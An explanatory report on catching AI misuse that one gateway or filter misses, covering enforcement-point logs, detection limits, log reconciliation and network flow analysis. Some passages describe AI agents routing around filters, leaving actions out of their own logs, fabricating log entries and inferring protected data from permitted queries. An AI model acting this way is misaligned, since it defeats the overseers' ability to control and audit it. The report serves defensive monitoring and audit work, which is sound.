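# Detecting AI misuse that a single enforcement point misses: network monitoring, usage auditing and independent audit

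## What is an enforcement point, and what does it record?

An enforcement point is a place where software checks each request to an AI system, or each action by one, against a policy and then allows, changes or refuses it. Examples include a company gateway, a content filter, and the interface (API) through which a provider sells access to its model. Organisations that want to catch misuse usually start at such a place, where requests already pass through one piece of software. Misuse is the use of an AI system for a purpose that the law, the provider's terms or the deploying organisation's own rules forbid, such as an employee pasting client records into a chatbot against company policy or a fraudster having a commercial model write scam letters.

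An enforcement point also keeps a record, called the boundary log, of the requests it handled and the decisions it made. The log covers only what reached that one place, though many organisations treat it as the record of what happened. AI use leaves other traces, such as network connections, payments and the logs of other companies, and outside auditors can examine records and staff that no gateway has access to. Anyone who wants to detect misuse that a single enforcement point misses needs to know how much these other sources add. The misuse considered here is mostly by people, but some of the evidence about detection comes from AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions itself.

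### One request, there and back

Suppose an employee at an insurance company runs a small program that sends a customer's letter to a language model and gets back a summary.

The letter leaves a laptop, where the company may run security software that controls which services a program can reach. It then reaches the company's AI gateway, a server between the company's programs and the model providers. The gateway checks the request's key and may scan the text for confidential data (data loss prevention) or forbidden topics. It then forwards the request, often under a single company-wide credential. The provider checks that credential and the account's limits, and may run the text through a classifier, a model that scores text for signs of harm. The main model answers, or declines because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The provider can then classify the answer, and the gateway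 can scan it before the employee's program receives it.

If the program is an agent, there is one more place to check, between the agent and the tools it uses.

| Place | What it can check | What its log can hold | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security software on the laptop | Which program connects to which service | Device, user, program, destination, time | Activity on devices that the company does not manage |
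| Company gateway | Key, text of request and answer | Key or user, time, model, text, cost, policy action | Requests that took another route; what the employee did with the answer |
| Provider's API | Account, limits, text in both directions | Account, key, time, text, classifier results | The person behind a company's key; the same person's use of other providers |
| The model itself | The request's meaning, as far as training covers it | No log of its own | A recorded decision: a refusal is just text in the answer |
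| Tool gateway | Tool, arguments, user, session | Each call with its decision | The conversation that led to the call, unless a shared trace number links the two |

Product documentation gives a fair picture of what a gateway records. Cloudflare's *Logging* page lists the prompt, response, provider, time, status, cost, duration, number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and user agent (the name the calling software reports for itself). If a request matches a data-loss rule, the entry can also include the rule and the resulting action. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* lists much the same fields, but notes that the product does not log cost and token figures for OpenAI's Files API.

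Products differ most in how they record identity. DreamFactory attributes each request to a user, a role and an application. Aptible attributes it to a scope and a key, and the key identifies a person only if one person holds it. None of the listed fields records the purpose of a request, so an investigator has to infer it from the text. A request to summarise a letter reads the same whether the employee is handling a claim or collecting private details to sell.

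A gateway in front of the model also misses much of what the surrounding application does. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the workflow of such an application into eight stages: the user's prompt, a query for available tools, the combined prompt to the model, the model's plan, the running of the tools, the assembly of a final prompt, the final response and its delivery. A gateway between the application and the model provider logs the plan to use a tool and, later, whatever the application reports to the model about the result, but it doesn't log the running of the tool, which happens elsewhere.

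### From the reference monitor to zero trust

The idea of a single checking point is half a century older than AI gateways. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained why computers at the time could not do this safely. Anderson singled out the threat of a malicious user, who already has legitimate access and uses it for hostile purposes. Operating systems had 100,000 instructions or more, much of this code ran with unrestricted privileges, and nobody could validate all of it.

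His remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with what the program's user may do, down to the kind of access (reading, say, or writing). Anderson set conditions for any mechanism that implements the idea:

1. It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can vouch for a mechanism that others can alter.
2. It must always be invoked, for every program, the operating system included.
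3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it to be correct.

The second condition is called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, treats it as the main basis of a protection system. Software must check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which matters for AI logs. The tutorial's glossary separates the principal, the entity that holds an authorisation and answers for its use, from the individuals behind it, and includes a term for a principal that several people may use. An API key shared by a whole team is such a principal, so the gateway can check the key perfectly and still not identify who sent the request.

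Current practice takes its vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that don't trust a device because of its location and that require authorisation for each request. It splits the old monitor into a policy decision point, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and eventually ending the connection. The policy engine, the part of the decision point that makes the decision, also logs it. In a system built this way, the reasons for a refusal and the details of the connection can therefore be in different logs, and an investigator needs both.

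*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies the same split to AI agents. Its gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session attributes to a separate policy engine, and logs every call with the decision. The engine needs the arguments because it can tell little about a call's potential harm from the tool's name. For example, a command that changes how many copies of a service are running is routine unless it sets the number to zero, which shuts the service down. Many products decide and enforce in one place, and "enforcement point" in its broad sense covers both.

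### Which conditions AI gateways and filters fail

Gateways usually fail the second of Anderson's conditions, and content filters the third. Whether they meet the first depends on the configuration.

Rose and colleagues want an organisation's resources to be reachable only through an enforcement point, such as a gateway. A company can arrange this for its own database but not for a commercial model, which is on the public internet and available to anyone with an account. The company's gateway controls the company's keys, but its log doesn't record any use that takes a bypass (a route that avoids the enforcement point).

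Complete mediation is hard to achieve and easy to overclaim, even for a designer who controls the whole system. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a tool gateway inside an operating system for AI agents, first claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths between agents and the system. It withdrew that claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. The gateway did mediate the two interfaces that agents mainly use, but six disclosed lower-level paths remained open. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) states that its gate's guarantees hold only if every action reaches the gate. Its code checker looks for calls that skip the gate, which makes accidental bypass harder but gives little protection against someone who bypasses the gate deliberately.

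*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that access checks sat in individual tools instead of covering the whole process, so an action that one tool refused could go ahead through another. It also found that rules written into the prompt, a common way of telling a model what it must not do, met none of Anderson's conditions.

An enforcement point can be tamper-proof even when its record is not. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) describes a setting that a request can carry to keep its prompt and response out of the log, though the entry still shows the model, cost and duration. The setting has a legitimate use, since some prompts contain data that nobody should store. But if an organisation accepts it, whoever writes the calling program decides whether investigators will later have any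 content to read.

Content filters cannot meet the third condition in their present form, because a filter that judges meaning is normally a learned model, and nobody can prove such a model correct line by line. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule against sending personally identifiable information (PII). Some rules depend on data that a program can check exactly, but only a fallible judge can assess whether a text "contains PII". Engineers can avoid this difficulty by narrowing the question. The gate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) keeps models out of the decision path, so the same input always produces the same decision and anyone can replay it. *NOMOS* (2026) distinguishes content filters, which govern what an agent says, from tool-call gates, which govern what it does. The narrow gate can be verified, but it only establishes that an action is on the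 permitted list. Misuse very often consists of permitted actions with a forbidden purpose, so the hard cases still need a fallible judge.

Another weakness of filters that look for forbidden content is that nobody notices in normal use when they miss something. The boundary log records the missed request as allowed, with nothing to distinguish it from the innocent requests around it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse by default and list what is allowed, because a mistake in such a system shows up quickly when someone complains about a refusal.

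Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a gateway that misses some traffic still stops and records a lot. Anderson was harsher about security added to a finished system. He thought it had little chance of success, and most AI gateways are added this way. For detection, a boundary log is strong evidence about the requests it contains, but it is not evidence that no others occurred.

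### Enforcement, monitoring and audit

Enforcement stops an act. Monitoring observes acts as they happen or soon after, so that somebody can respond. Audit reconstructs them later to check whether the controls worked. One gateway can serve all three purposes, which is probably why people treat them as one, but they work under different constraints. An enforcement point has to allow or block a request before it goes through, usually within moments and with whatever information is available, while an auditor can take weeks and ask other organisations for their records.

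An enforcement point that keeps a history is partly a monitoring tool. Rose and colleagues contrast checks that treat each request singly with checks that consider what the same user did recently. In their example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A jump to more than 100 can trigger an alert, even though a single-request check would pass every one because the officer has permission to open them.

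AI developers use a similar division. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates access restrictions from monitoring. Access restrictions limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Monitoring means detecting attempts to get at those capabilities, using classifiers, the model's internal activity or people who read its output, and responding to them. The paper counts only deliberate harm against the developer's intent as misuse. Zhang and colleagues argue that monitoring deserves more attention than access restrictions because failures in these applications are unavoidable and operators should plan for them as ordinary events.

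An audit can check how much misuse the other two methods miss, which their own output cannot show. For example, a gateway that blocked 300 requests last month may be working well, or may have missed 3,000 others (both figures are invented). One way to find out is to have a red team, testers who play the adversary, try to misuse the system. Shah and colleagues propose giving the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend. Such tests are useful, but Anderson pointed out in 1972 that although testers can reveal flaws, the system's security remains unknown if they find none.

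The other way is to examine what real users did, which depends on artefacts, the traces an act leaves for an investigator to examine later. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed whether reliably recording a breach might replace preventing it. They compared this to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where a thief can get in but leaves visible damage. They wrote that computers seldom used this approach because a clever attacker can undo logical damage, along with the internal record of it. An audit that relies on one log has the same weakness, and a second record kept by someone else is much harder for the attacker to alter.

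### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well a detector works, whether it is a filter, a monitoring system or a human reviewer. Recall is the share of misuse that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent activity that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual misuse.

An invented example shows how they differ. Of 1,000 requests through a gateway, 20 are misuse and 980 are innocent. The filter flags 65 requests, 16 of them misuse and 49 innocent.

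- Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

If a filter catches 80% of misuse and flags only 5% of innocent requests, 75% of its alerts are still false alarms, because innocent requests are much more common than misuse.

Calculating recall requires knowing how much misuse there was, but a boundary log can only supply cases that reached the boundary. Suppose employees sent another 20 forbidden requests from their own accounts, bypassing the gateway. The boundary log would be unchanged. The filter would still have flagged 16, but now out of 40 forbidden requests, so its recall over all the misuse would be 40%.

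## Why does one boundary miss misuse, and when does it leave no trace there?

A boundary log may not reveal misuse for three reasons. The activity may never have reached the boundary, it may have passed because every request was permitted, or the record of it may be missing or false. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, a better classifier may help with permitted requests, but not with traffic that never reached the boundary.

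### Activity that never reaches the boundary

Suppose the employee at the insurance company wants a model to identify wealthy customers from their letters so that she can sell the list. She could paste the letters into a personal chatbot account, or open an account with a provider that her employer doesn't use. She could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computer.

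The company's gateway logs none of this. The provider of a chatbot account has a record, though it has no particular reason to connect the account with an insurer. A local model has no provider to keep a record, and once downloaded, it can run without a network connection.

Agents can bypass a check too. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose outgoing email passes through a filter for sensitive information. The agent can also send data out of the company through a web-browsing tool, which has no filter.

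### Misuse made of permitted requests

Someone who steals a colleague's valid key passes every check on keys and limits, and the log records the thief's requests as the colleague's. The requests may come at an odd time or from an odd network address, but not if the thief works office hours from inside the company.

Permitted steps can also combine into something forbidden. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak data. In another example, a bank separates its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, and the information barrier fails even though each agent stayed within its permissions. A person can exploit the same weakness by decomposition,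 which means splitting a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless.

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) measured how much this matters in a system of five agents that processed online orders. The evidence concerns agents that broke rules, not people who misused agents. In one violation, an ordering agent passed European customers' data to a shipping agent, which forwarded it to an analytics agent in the United States. The first transfer passed its check because the data was not yet going to a foreign destination, and the second passed because the check had no information about where the data came from.

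In Pathak and Jain's test, separate checks at each agent prevented 78.8% of the planted violations, a central gateway prevented 89.4%, and their own system, which tracks data through every transfer, prevented 98.3%. The other two had no access to the tracking data, so the comparison is stronger evidence that this data helps than that their system is better.

### Missing and altered records

Some records are lost without malicious intent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two programs wrote to one audit log at the same time, 9.66% of the entries vanished without an error message, and with eight programs the loss was 31.32%. Organisations also delete logs after a set period or never store the content, for example by using the Cloudflare setting that keeps prompts and responses out of the log.

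A log entry can be preserved but contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar point about a log that shows only what action occurred, when, and whether the policy permitted it. An investigator could learn from that log that something left the company, but not whether it contained protected data.

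The worst case is a log that the watched party writes. Engineers often protect such logs with signatures and hash chains. Each entry in a hash chain includes a fingerprint of the one before, so an outsider who holds a copy of a fingerprint can detect later edits to the entries it covers. But an action that was never logged leaves no break in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a teaching example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

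*Hearsay* (2026) describes a way to catch such gaps in the logs of agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent. A harness has to call a model, so a separate process records every request and reply at that point and keeps its log where the harness can't reach it. A program then checks each log against the other, which is called reconciliation. Material found only in the outside log points to an omission, and material found only in the harness's log points to a fabrication or a rewrite. Zhao reports that in a small test, the outside log flagged all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none. The hash chain missed them because it protected the log as the harness wrote it, with the omissions and fabrications already in it.

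### When innocent use and misuse leave the same log

Zhao uses two possible histories to prove that an agent's log can't always show whether the agent complied. In both, the agent sends emails a and b with approval. In one, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. Either "compliant" or "violation" would be wrong for one of the histories, so the only correct answer is that the log can't settle the question. A more capable model or a longer investigation can't change this if it still reads only the log.

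The argument also applies to people. If a clerk with a forbidden purpose sends exactly the requests that an honest clerk would send, no analysis of the gateway's log can tell the two clerks apart.

The logs of innocent users and misusers usually differ somewhat. The standard measure of this difference is the total variation distance (TV). Any set of possible logs has one probability under misuse and another under innocent use, and TV is the largest difference between the two over all sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

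The limit on detection follows in one step. Call the distribution of logs from innocent use P₀ and the distribution from misuse P₁. A detector flags some set of logs, F. Its recall is P₁(F), its false positive rate is P₀(F), and the difference between them cannot exceed the largest difference available:

recall − false positive rate = P₁(F) − P₀(F) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states the same bound in terms of balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of innocent cases that a detector correctly passes. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. A detector reaches this limit by flagging every log that is more probable under misuse than under innocent use. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't raise the limit.

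An invented example shows how the bound works. Suppose a log can show only three patterns of use.

| Pattern in the log (invented figures) | Innocent users | Misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests | 70% | 40% |
| Many requests in office hours | 25% | 30% |
| Many requests at night | 5% | 30% |

The TV is 30 percentage points. A detector that flags both patterns with many requests reaches that gap, with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%. If 20 of 1,000 users are misusers, it flags 12 of them along with 294 innocent people, a precision of about 4%. Flagging only the night pattern gives a smaller gap of 25 points, but it flags 6 misusers and 49 innocent people, a precision of about 11%. The TV limits the gap any rule can achieve but doesn't determine which rule to choose, and an organisation with few investigators would probably prefer the second.

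As Xu notes, the TV can be above 0 even when a single log fits both an innocent and a guilty explanation. The log may still be much more common under one of them, which makes it useful evidence, though not proof. The TV also depends on how misusers behave, not just on the logging system, because they influence P₁. The better they imitate ordinary users, the lower the limit on how well any detector can perform.

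The same reasoning explains why software can sometimes infer omissions from a single log. Pathak and Jain trained a statistical model on the normal order of events in their agents' logs, and it detected 92.3% of omissions. Removing an entry usually disturbed that order, so the logs differed. Pathak and Jain attribute the 7.7% it missed mainly to unfamiliar but valid sequences, such as new kinds of retry.

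Working detectors can perform far below the ceiling. Xu tested nine language models as monitors of a service that held several customers' personal data, looking for leaks by the system rather than misuse by a person. Each monitor read one exchange and judged whether the reply contained another customer's data. In the hardest version, the right and wrong values were interchangeable, so the TV was 0 and the monitors scored about 50%, the best possible score. In the easiest version, the wrong value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling them to check the value's type raised their average from about 59% to 84%. Much of what a monitor misses may therefore already be visible in the record, and improving the instructions takes less effort than adding a new source of data.

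Unfamiliar tactics are harder to detect. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated groups of up to 10,000 accounts that gathered information about a service through valid requests, with three requests per account. One detector, which used only the service's own records, caught every attack of the types it was trained on, with no false alarms, but only 3% of attacks of other types. The accounts followed scripts against an artificial service, so the exact figures may not carry over to real ones, but a high score on known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

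### When a second record helps

If the boundary log cannot separate misuse from innocent use, Tavakkoli and colleagues see three options: add context that distinguishes the two, disclose less through the service, or accept some leakage. A second record adds that context only if it differs between cases that look the same in the first. A copy of the gateway's log in another database adds nothing about requests that bypassed the gateway. A second classifier reading the same text may use the text better, but it is still limited by the information in that text.

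The second record can help reveal a bypass even if it looks normal by itself. Suppose each request makes one connection, and the gateway logs 40 requests from a laptop while the network logs 60 connections from it to AI providers. Either count would be normal alone, but the 20 extra connections suggest that some requests bypassed the gateway.

Xu's experiment shows that models do better with a real second record than with one they imagine. In the version where a single exchange revealed nothing, Xu told the models to imagine how the system would have replied if the other customer's data had been different, and then to compare the replies. They scored 50.4%, which is chance. When Xu reran the request with that data changed and gave the models the result with the same comparison rule, they scored 90.0%. With a record of the correct value but no rule for comparing it, they scored only 68.2%.

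Checking more data can also cause more false alarms. When replies varied in wording from run to run, comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of those elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of innocent exchanges.

The table below matches types of misuse with observation points, which are places where some traces of AI use are visible. Its entries are deductions from where each record originates, not measured rates. A flow log is a network record that shows who connected to what, when, and how much data was transferred, but not the content.

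| Misuse | Company gateway's log | AI provider's records | Company network's flow log | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account on a company laptop | Nothing | Account and text, with no clear link to the company | Connection to the provider | Program and destination, in the laptop's security software |
| Personal account on a private phone, over a mobile network | Nothing | Account and text, with no clear link to the company | Nothing | Perhaps a payment for the account |
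| Open-weight model on a company computer | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps the download | Model files and running program |
| Open-weight model on a private computer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, until someone uses the output |
| Stolen key used through the gateway | Valid requests in the owner's name | Valid requests under the company's credential | Perhaps an unfamiliar source | No matching activity on the owner's laptop |
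| Harmful sequence of permitted steps | Each step, with no violation | Text of the steps that reached the model | Ordinary connections | Tool records that may show where data went |
| Permitted request with a forbidden purpose | Same as innocent use | Same as innocent use | Same as innocent use | Nothing, until someone acts on the answer |
| Request whose content the gateway did not store | Time, model and size | Text, if the provider keeps it | Connection and volume | Perhaps a copy on the laptop |
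| Deleted or altered log entry | A gap or a false entry, perhaps unrecognisable | The request, if the provider keeps it | A connection with no matching entry | Perhaps a backup |

The table lists no trace of the AI use anywhere when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. If the employee needed company data, copying it to her own machine may have left a trace, but a person who writes scam letters at home needs no such data. Investigators can then only start from the consequences, such as a victim's complaint. They also have to start there when a permitted request has a forbidden purpose, even though three separate organisations or systems may hold a perfect record of the request.

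### A boundary that nothing can avoid

Some designers would rather achieve complete mediation, in which every action must pass through the boundary. They think adding more observers is the wrong response.

McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, makes this argument about agents. Every system has a range of actions it can perform and a range that its rules cover. In most systems, different teams set the two ranges, so they don't match. Some possible actions have no rule, and some rules govern actions that the system can't perform. Another filter may reduce the number of possible actions that have no rule, but it doesn't make the two ranges equal.

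McCann supports this with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given non-trivial policy. His solution is to take away the program's ability to act directly. The program can only produce a structured description of a proposed action, which a separate component checks before performing or refusing the action. That component only has to decide whether the request has the required permission, rather than predict what an arbitrary program will do.

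The theorem is less of a problem for monitoring than it may sound, because it concerns a general method for judging all programs, while an investigator usually has a finite record of past events. McCann acknowledges that content filters avoid the problem by judging one output at a time, though those judgments can still be wrong.

McCann also calculates the chance of a miss when a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act. Each action then has a 1% chance of falling outside the monitor's coverage. Over 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 1,000, it is 99.996%.

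The arithmetic is correct, but independence is a strong assumption because agents repeat themselves. In a hypothetical case where 1% of agents always use an uncovered route and the rest never do, the chance that a given agent has an unseen action is 1%, whether it performs 100 actions or 1,000. By contrast, a person who deliberately looks for the gap may escape observation on the first attempt.

The 63% also includes uncovered actions that are innocent. If one action in 1,000 is a violation (also an invented figure) and violations are no more likely than other actions to take an uncovered route, the chance of at least one uncovered violation in 100 actions is about 0.1%.

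The same assumption makes detection look easier than prevention, because preventing harm may require stopping every forbidden act, while catching a repeat offender requires noticing only one. A weak monitor that flags 5% of forbidden acts, independently of each other, has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one in 100. But a misuser who has found one unwatched route will probably keep using it, which makes this figure too optimistic and McCann's too pessimistic. The 1% figure is a good argument for preventing catastrophic single actions at the boundary, but a poor estimate of how much misuse monitoring will miss.

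McCann acknowledges that his design governs actions and not what a model says, that it requires engineers to rebuild most existing agent systems, and that it will faithfully enforce a bad policy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that its architecture produces evidence for every decision that is "complete by construction", but such a record can be complete only for decisions made inside the architecture. An insurer that rebuilt its claims system this way could be confident that no agent touches the customer database unrecorded, but the system would have no record of employees using AI on their own phones.

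### Rules about sequences, and enforcement out of the agent's reach

Even if a boundary covers every step an agent takes, the checks there must still detect harmful sequences of individually permitted steps. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that take an agent's earlier steps into account. Before each step, a policy takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step, and a shared record of what other agents have done, and returns the probability that the next step would break the rule.

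One of their policies deals with leaks. The system labels data by sensitivity and records the highest level that the agent has read. When the agent tries to send anything outside the company, the policy calculates a score by dividing that level by the top of the scale. If the agent has read data at level 3 on a scale that ends at 4 (invented values), the score is 0.75, and the system might block the email or ask a person to approve it. If the agent has read nothing sensitive, the score is 0 and the same email goes out. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores what the agent did earlier, so it has to allow both emails or neither.

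Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent is supposed to call the policy check itself and can skip it. They prefer checks before each step to reviews of the log afterwards, although a review is the only option when a company uses somebody else's agent and receives only its logs. Their proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment, and they concede that an agent that can write and run code may get around the check.

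*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026), by Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues at the data company Redpanda, describes a design that keeps the check out of the agent's reach. Identities, policies and audit records travel through channels that the agent can neither read nor write. In the paper's demonstration, agents manage investment portfolios for several clients. When an agent requests a client's holdings, the gateway adds the client's name from the agent's credential, so the agent can't request someone else's portfolio by mistake or on purpose. The infrastructure also writes the audit record, so the agent can't alter it. But the design depends on trusting the platform's operator and the people who write the policies. If one of them is the misuser, the audit record is under the control of the party it should help investigate.

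Another Redpanda team, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), tested this kind of enforcement in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They gave 71 tasks to agents based on four models, using imitations of two commercial ticketing systems. All the agents in the main comparison received written rules about handling data, and some also worked behind a boundary that could refuse a request, narrow it, or remove protected data from the response. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

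The boundary cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. With each group of similar tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The share of runs in which the agent completed its task fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some tasks required actions that the policy forbade. Runs that were both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The tasks focused on situations where the policy should intervene, so the results are weak evidence of how often such a boundary would obstruct ordinary work. The team also assumed that every call passed through the boundary and did not study bypasses.

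The few remaining failures are the most relevant to detection. In four of 1,065 runs with the full boundary, the final answer contained a protected value that had never reached the model. The agent had worked it out from information it was allowed to see. In another run, the agent learned something about a hidden field from a series of permitted queries. The boundary had worked as designed, and the policy allowed each call.

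Millstone and colleagues suggest several defences that they did not test, including less precise counts, a minimum size for any group a query may describe, and a budget that limits what one user can learn over a series of queries. The budget would require a trustworthy record of that user's earlier queries, because the latest query may look ordinary.

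## What can network traffic show that the boundary cannot?

A company's network carries the connections that its AI gateway handles and many others. A firewall or router usually keeps its own flow log of these connections, which can reveal AI use that bypassed the gateway. Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted, so an observer has to rely on what encryption leaves visible.

### What an encrypted connection gives away

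Suppose the employee at the insurance company opens a personal chatbot account on her work laptop. The laptop first uses a DNS server to look up the numerical address for the chatbot's domain name. It then connects to that address and starts a handshake under TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol. Anyone on the network path can normally read the first message of the handshake. The message names the server, because many services can share one address, and lists the encryption methods that the laptop's software supports. The observer can't read the conversation itself but can still record how much data goes each way and when.

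The list of encryption methods varies between programs, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, simulated traffic between AI agents and remote tools, and the fingerprint showed that a program rather than a browser had opened the connections. Such a connection would be worth investigating on a claims handler's laptop. But the fingerprint identifies a software library, which many harmless programs may share. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which proposes a more detailed method for agents that browse the web, earlier work used handshake fingerprints only to distinguish bots from people.

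Some of these clues are often missing. An extension of TLS called Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name. Many services also use a content-delivery network, a company whose servers pass on traffic for many unrelated sites from the same addresses. The table covers each obstacle separately.

| Clue | If the server name is encrypted | If services share a cloud address | If the device is personal but on the company's Wi-Fi |
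|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | Remains if the device uses the company's DNS server | Remains, but the observer must match it to the right connection | Remains unless the device uses an outside encrypted DNS service |
| Server name | Hidden | Remains | Remains |
| Software fingerprint | Mostly remains | Remains | Remains, but the company doesn't know what is normal for the device |
| Address | Remains | Identifies only the cloud company | Remains |
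| Volume and timing | Remain | Remain, perhaps mixed with other services | Remain, often with no link to a named employee |

When a connection's server name is encrypted and its address is shared with other services, the DNS lookup may be the only remaining clue to which service was used. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program that searches Windows computers for unapproved AI agents and uses each computer's cached DNS lookups to work out where connections go. For a provider behind a shared delivery network, this worked for only one to five minutes before the cache entry expired, and a scan caught an agent only about a third of the time if it connected intermittently. A company that logs every lookup on its own DNS server can trace older connections, though it may still have to guess if a laptop looked up two services at the same address.

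The observer also needs to know which names belong to AI services. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries, partly because the same model may be available from its developer, from a cloud platform under the customer's own subdomain, and from resellers that offer hundreds of models through one interface. Anyone can set up a relay, a server that passes requests on to a provider, under a name that isn't on any list, and Canale and Soulis's program missed such relays.

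Behaviour alone is not a reliable way to recognise an agent, because ordinary programs also hold connections open and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested two rules based only on behaviour against "behavioural twins", in which the same program talks to a service without AI. Both rules flagged every twin. Their own program, which takes the identity of the service into account, flagged none of the twins and detected each of 12 test agents in most runs. The test is good evidence that the simple rules fail, but it took place on one workstation, so it is only weak evidence of how well their program would work across a company.

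Companies can also decrypt the traffic by installing their own certificate on every work computer, which lets a proxy open each connection, inspect it and encrypt it again. When Sohail did this, entire tool calls became readable, including database queries and file paths. Yet an intrusion detection system with 44,236 active rules raised no useful alert on the agents' traffic, encrypted or decrypted. The traffic was legitimate, so no alert was needed, but Sohail concludes that the same rules would also have missed a harmful call because none of them covered this kind of traffic. Decryption gives the company a second place to read content, but someone still has to judge that content. Decryption also fails on personal devices that lack the certificate.

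### Matching a flow log with a gateway log

A flow log is most useful when an investigator compares it with the gateway's log, but comparing the number of connections with the number of requests rarely works. The earlier example of 40 logged requests and 60 connections assumed that each request opens its own connection, but real programs often keep a connection open and send many requests through it. In one of Sohail's tests, a program sent roughly 600 requests in a minute, and the network monitor recorded fewer than 12 connections, probably because the program reused them. Errors can increase the number of connections, because a program that gets no answer may connect several times for a single request.

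The investigator therefore compares who connected and how much data they sent. The figures below are invented and cover one day at the insurance company, which requires all AI traffic to go through its gateway.

| From | To | Connections (flow log) | Data sent (flow log) | Requests (gateway log) | Data sent (gateway log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop A | Gateway | 12 | 6.5 MB | 300 | 6.0 MB |
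| Laptop B | Gateway | 55 | 2.3 MB | 40 | 2.0 MB |
| Laptop C | Gateway | 20 | 3.2 MB | 60 | 3.0 MB |
| Gateway | AI provider | 30 | 11.9 MB | 400 | 11.0 MB |
| Laptop C | AI provider | 8 | 45.0 MB | None | None |
| Server D | AI provider | 96 | 0.4 MB | None | None |

1. Choose a period and align the clocks of the two logs. Include connections that started earlier, since some equipment writes an entry only when a connection ends.
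2. Pick out every connection to a known AI provider. There are 134, and together they sent 57.3 MB.
3. Compare the totals. The gateway logged 400 requests and 11.0 MB. The number of connections raises no suspicion, but the network carried 46.3 MB more than the gateway recorded.
4. Allow for overhead. Encryption, message headers and retries add to the network figure. The gateway's own connections sent 11.9 MB for 11.0 MB of logged requests, so overhead explains 0.9 MB of the difference and leaves 45.4 MB.
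5. Sort the connections by source. Only the gateway should contact the provider, but laptop C and server D did so directly. They sent exactly the missing 45.4 MB.
6. Find out which program opened those connections, using the security software on the two machines.

Laptop B made 15 more connections than requests. The extra connections were probably retries, because the data volumes nearly match. Laptop C's 45 MB could be customer files being sent to a personal account, or harmless personal files such as holiday photos.

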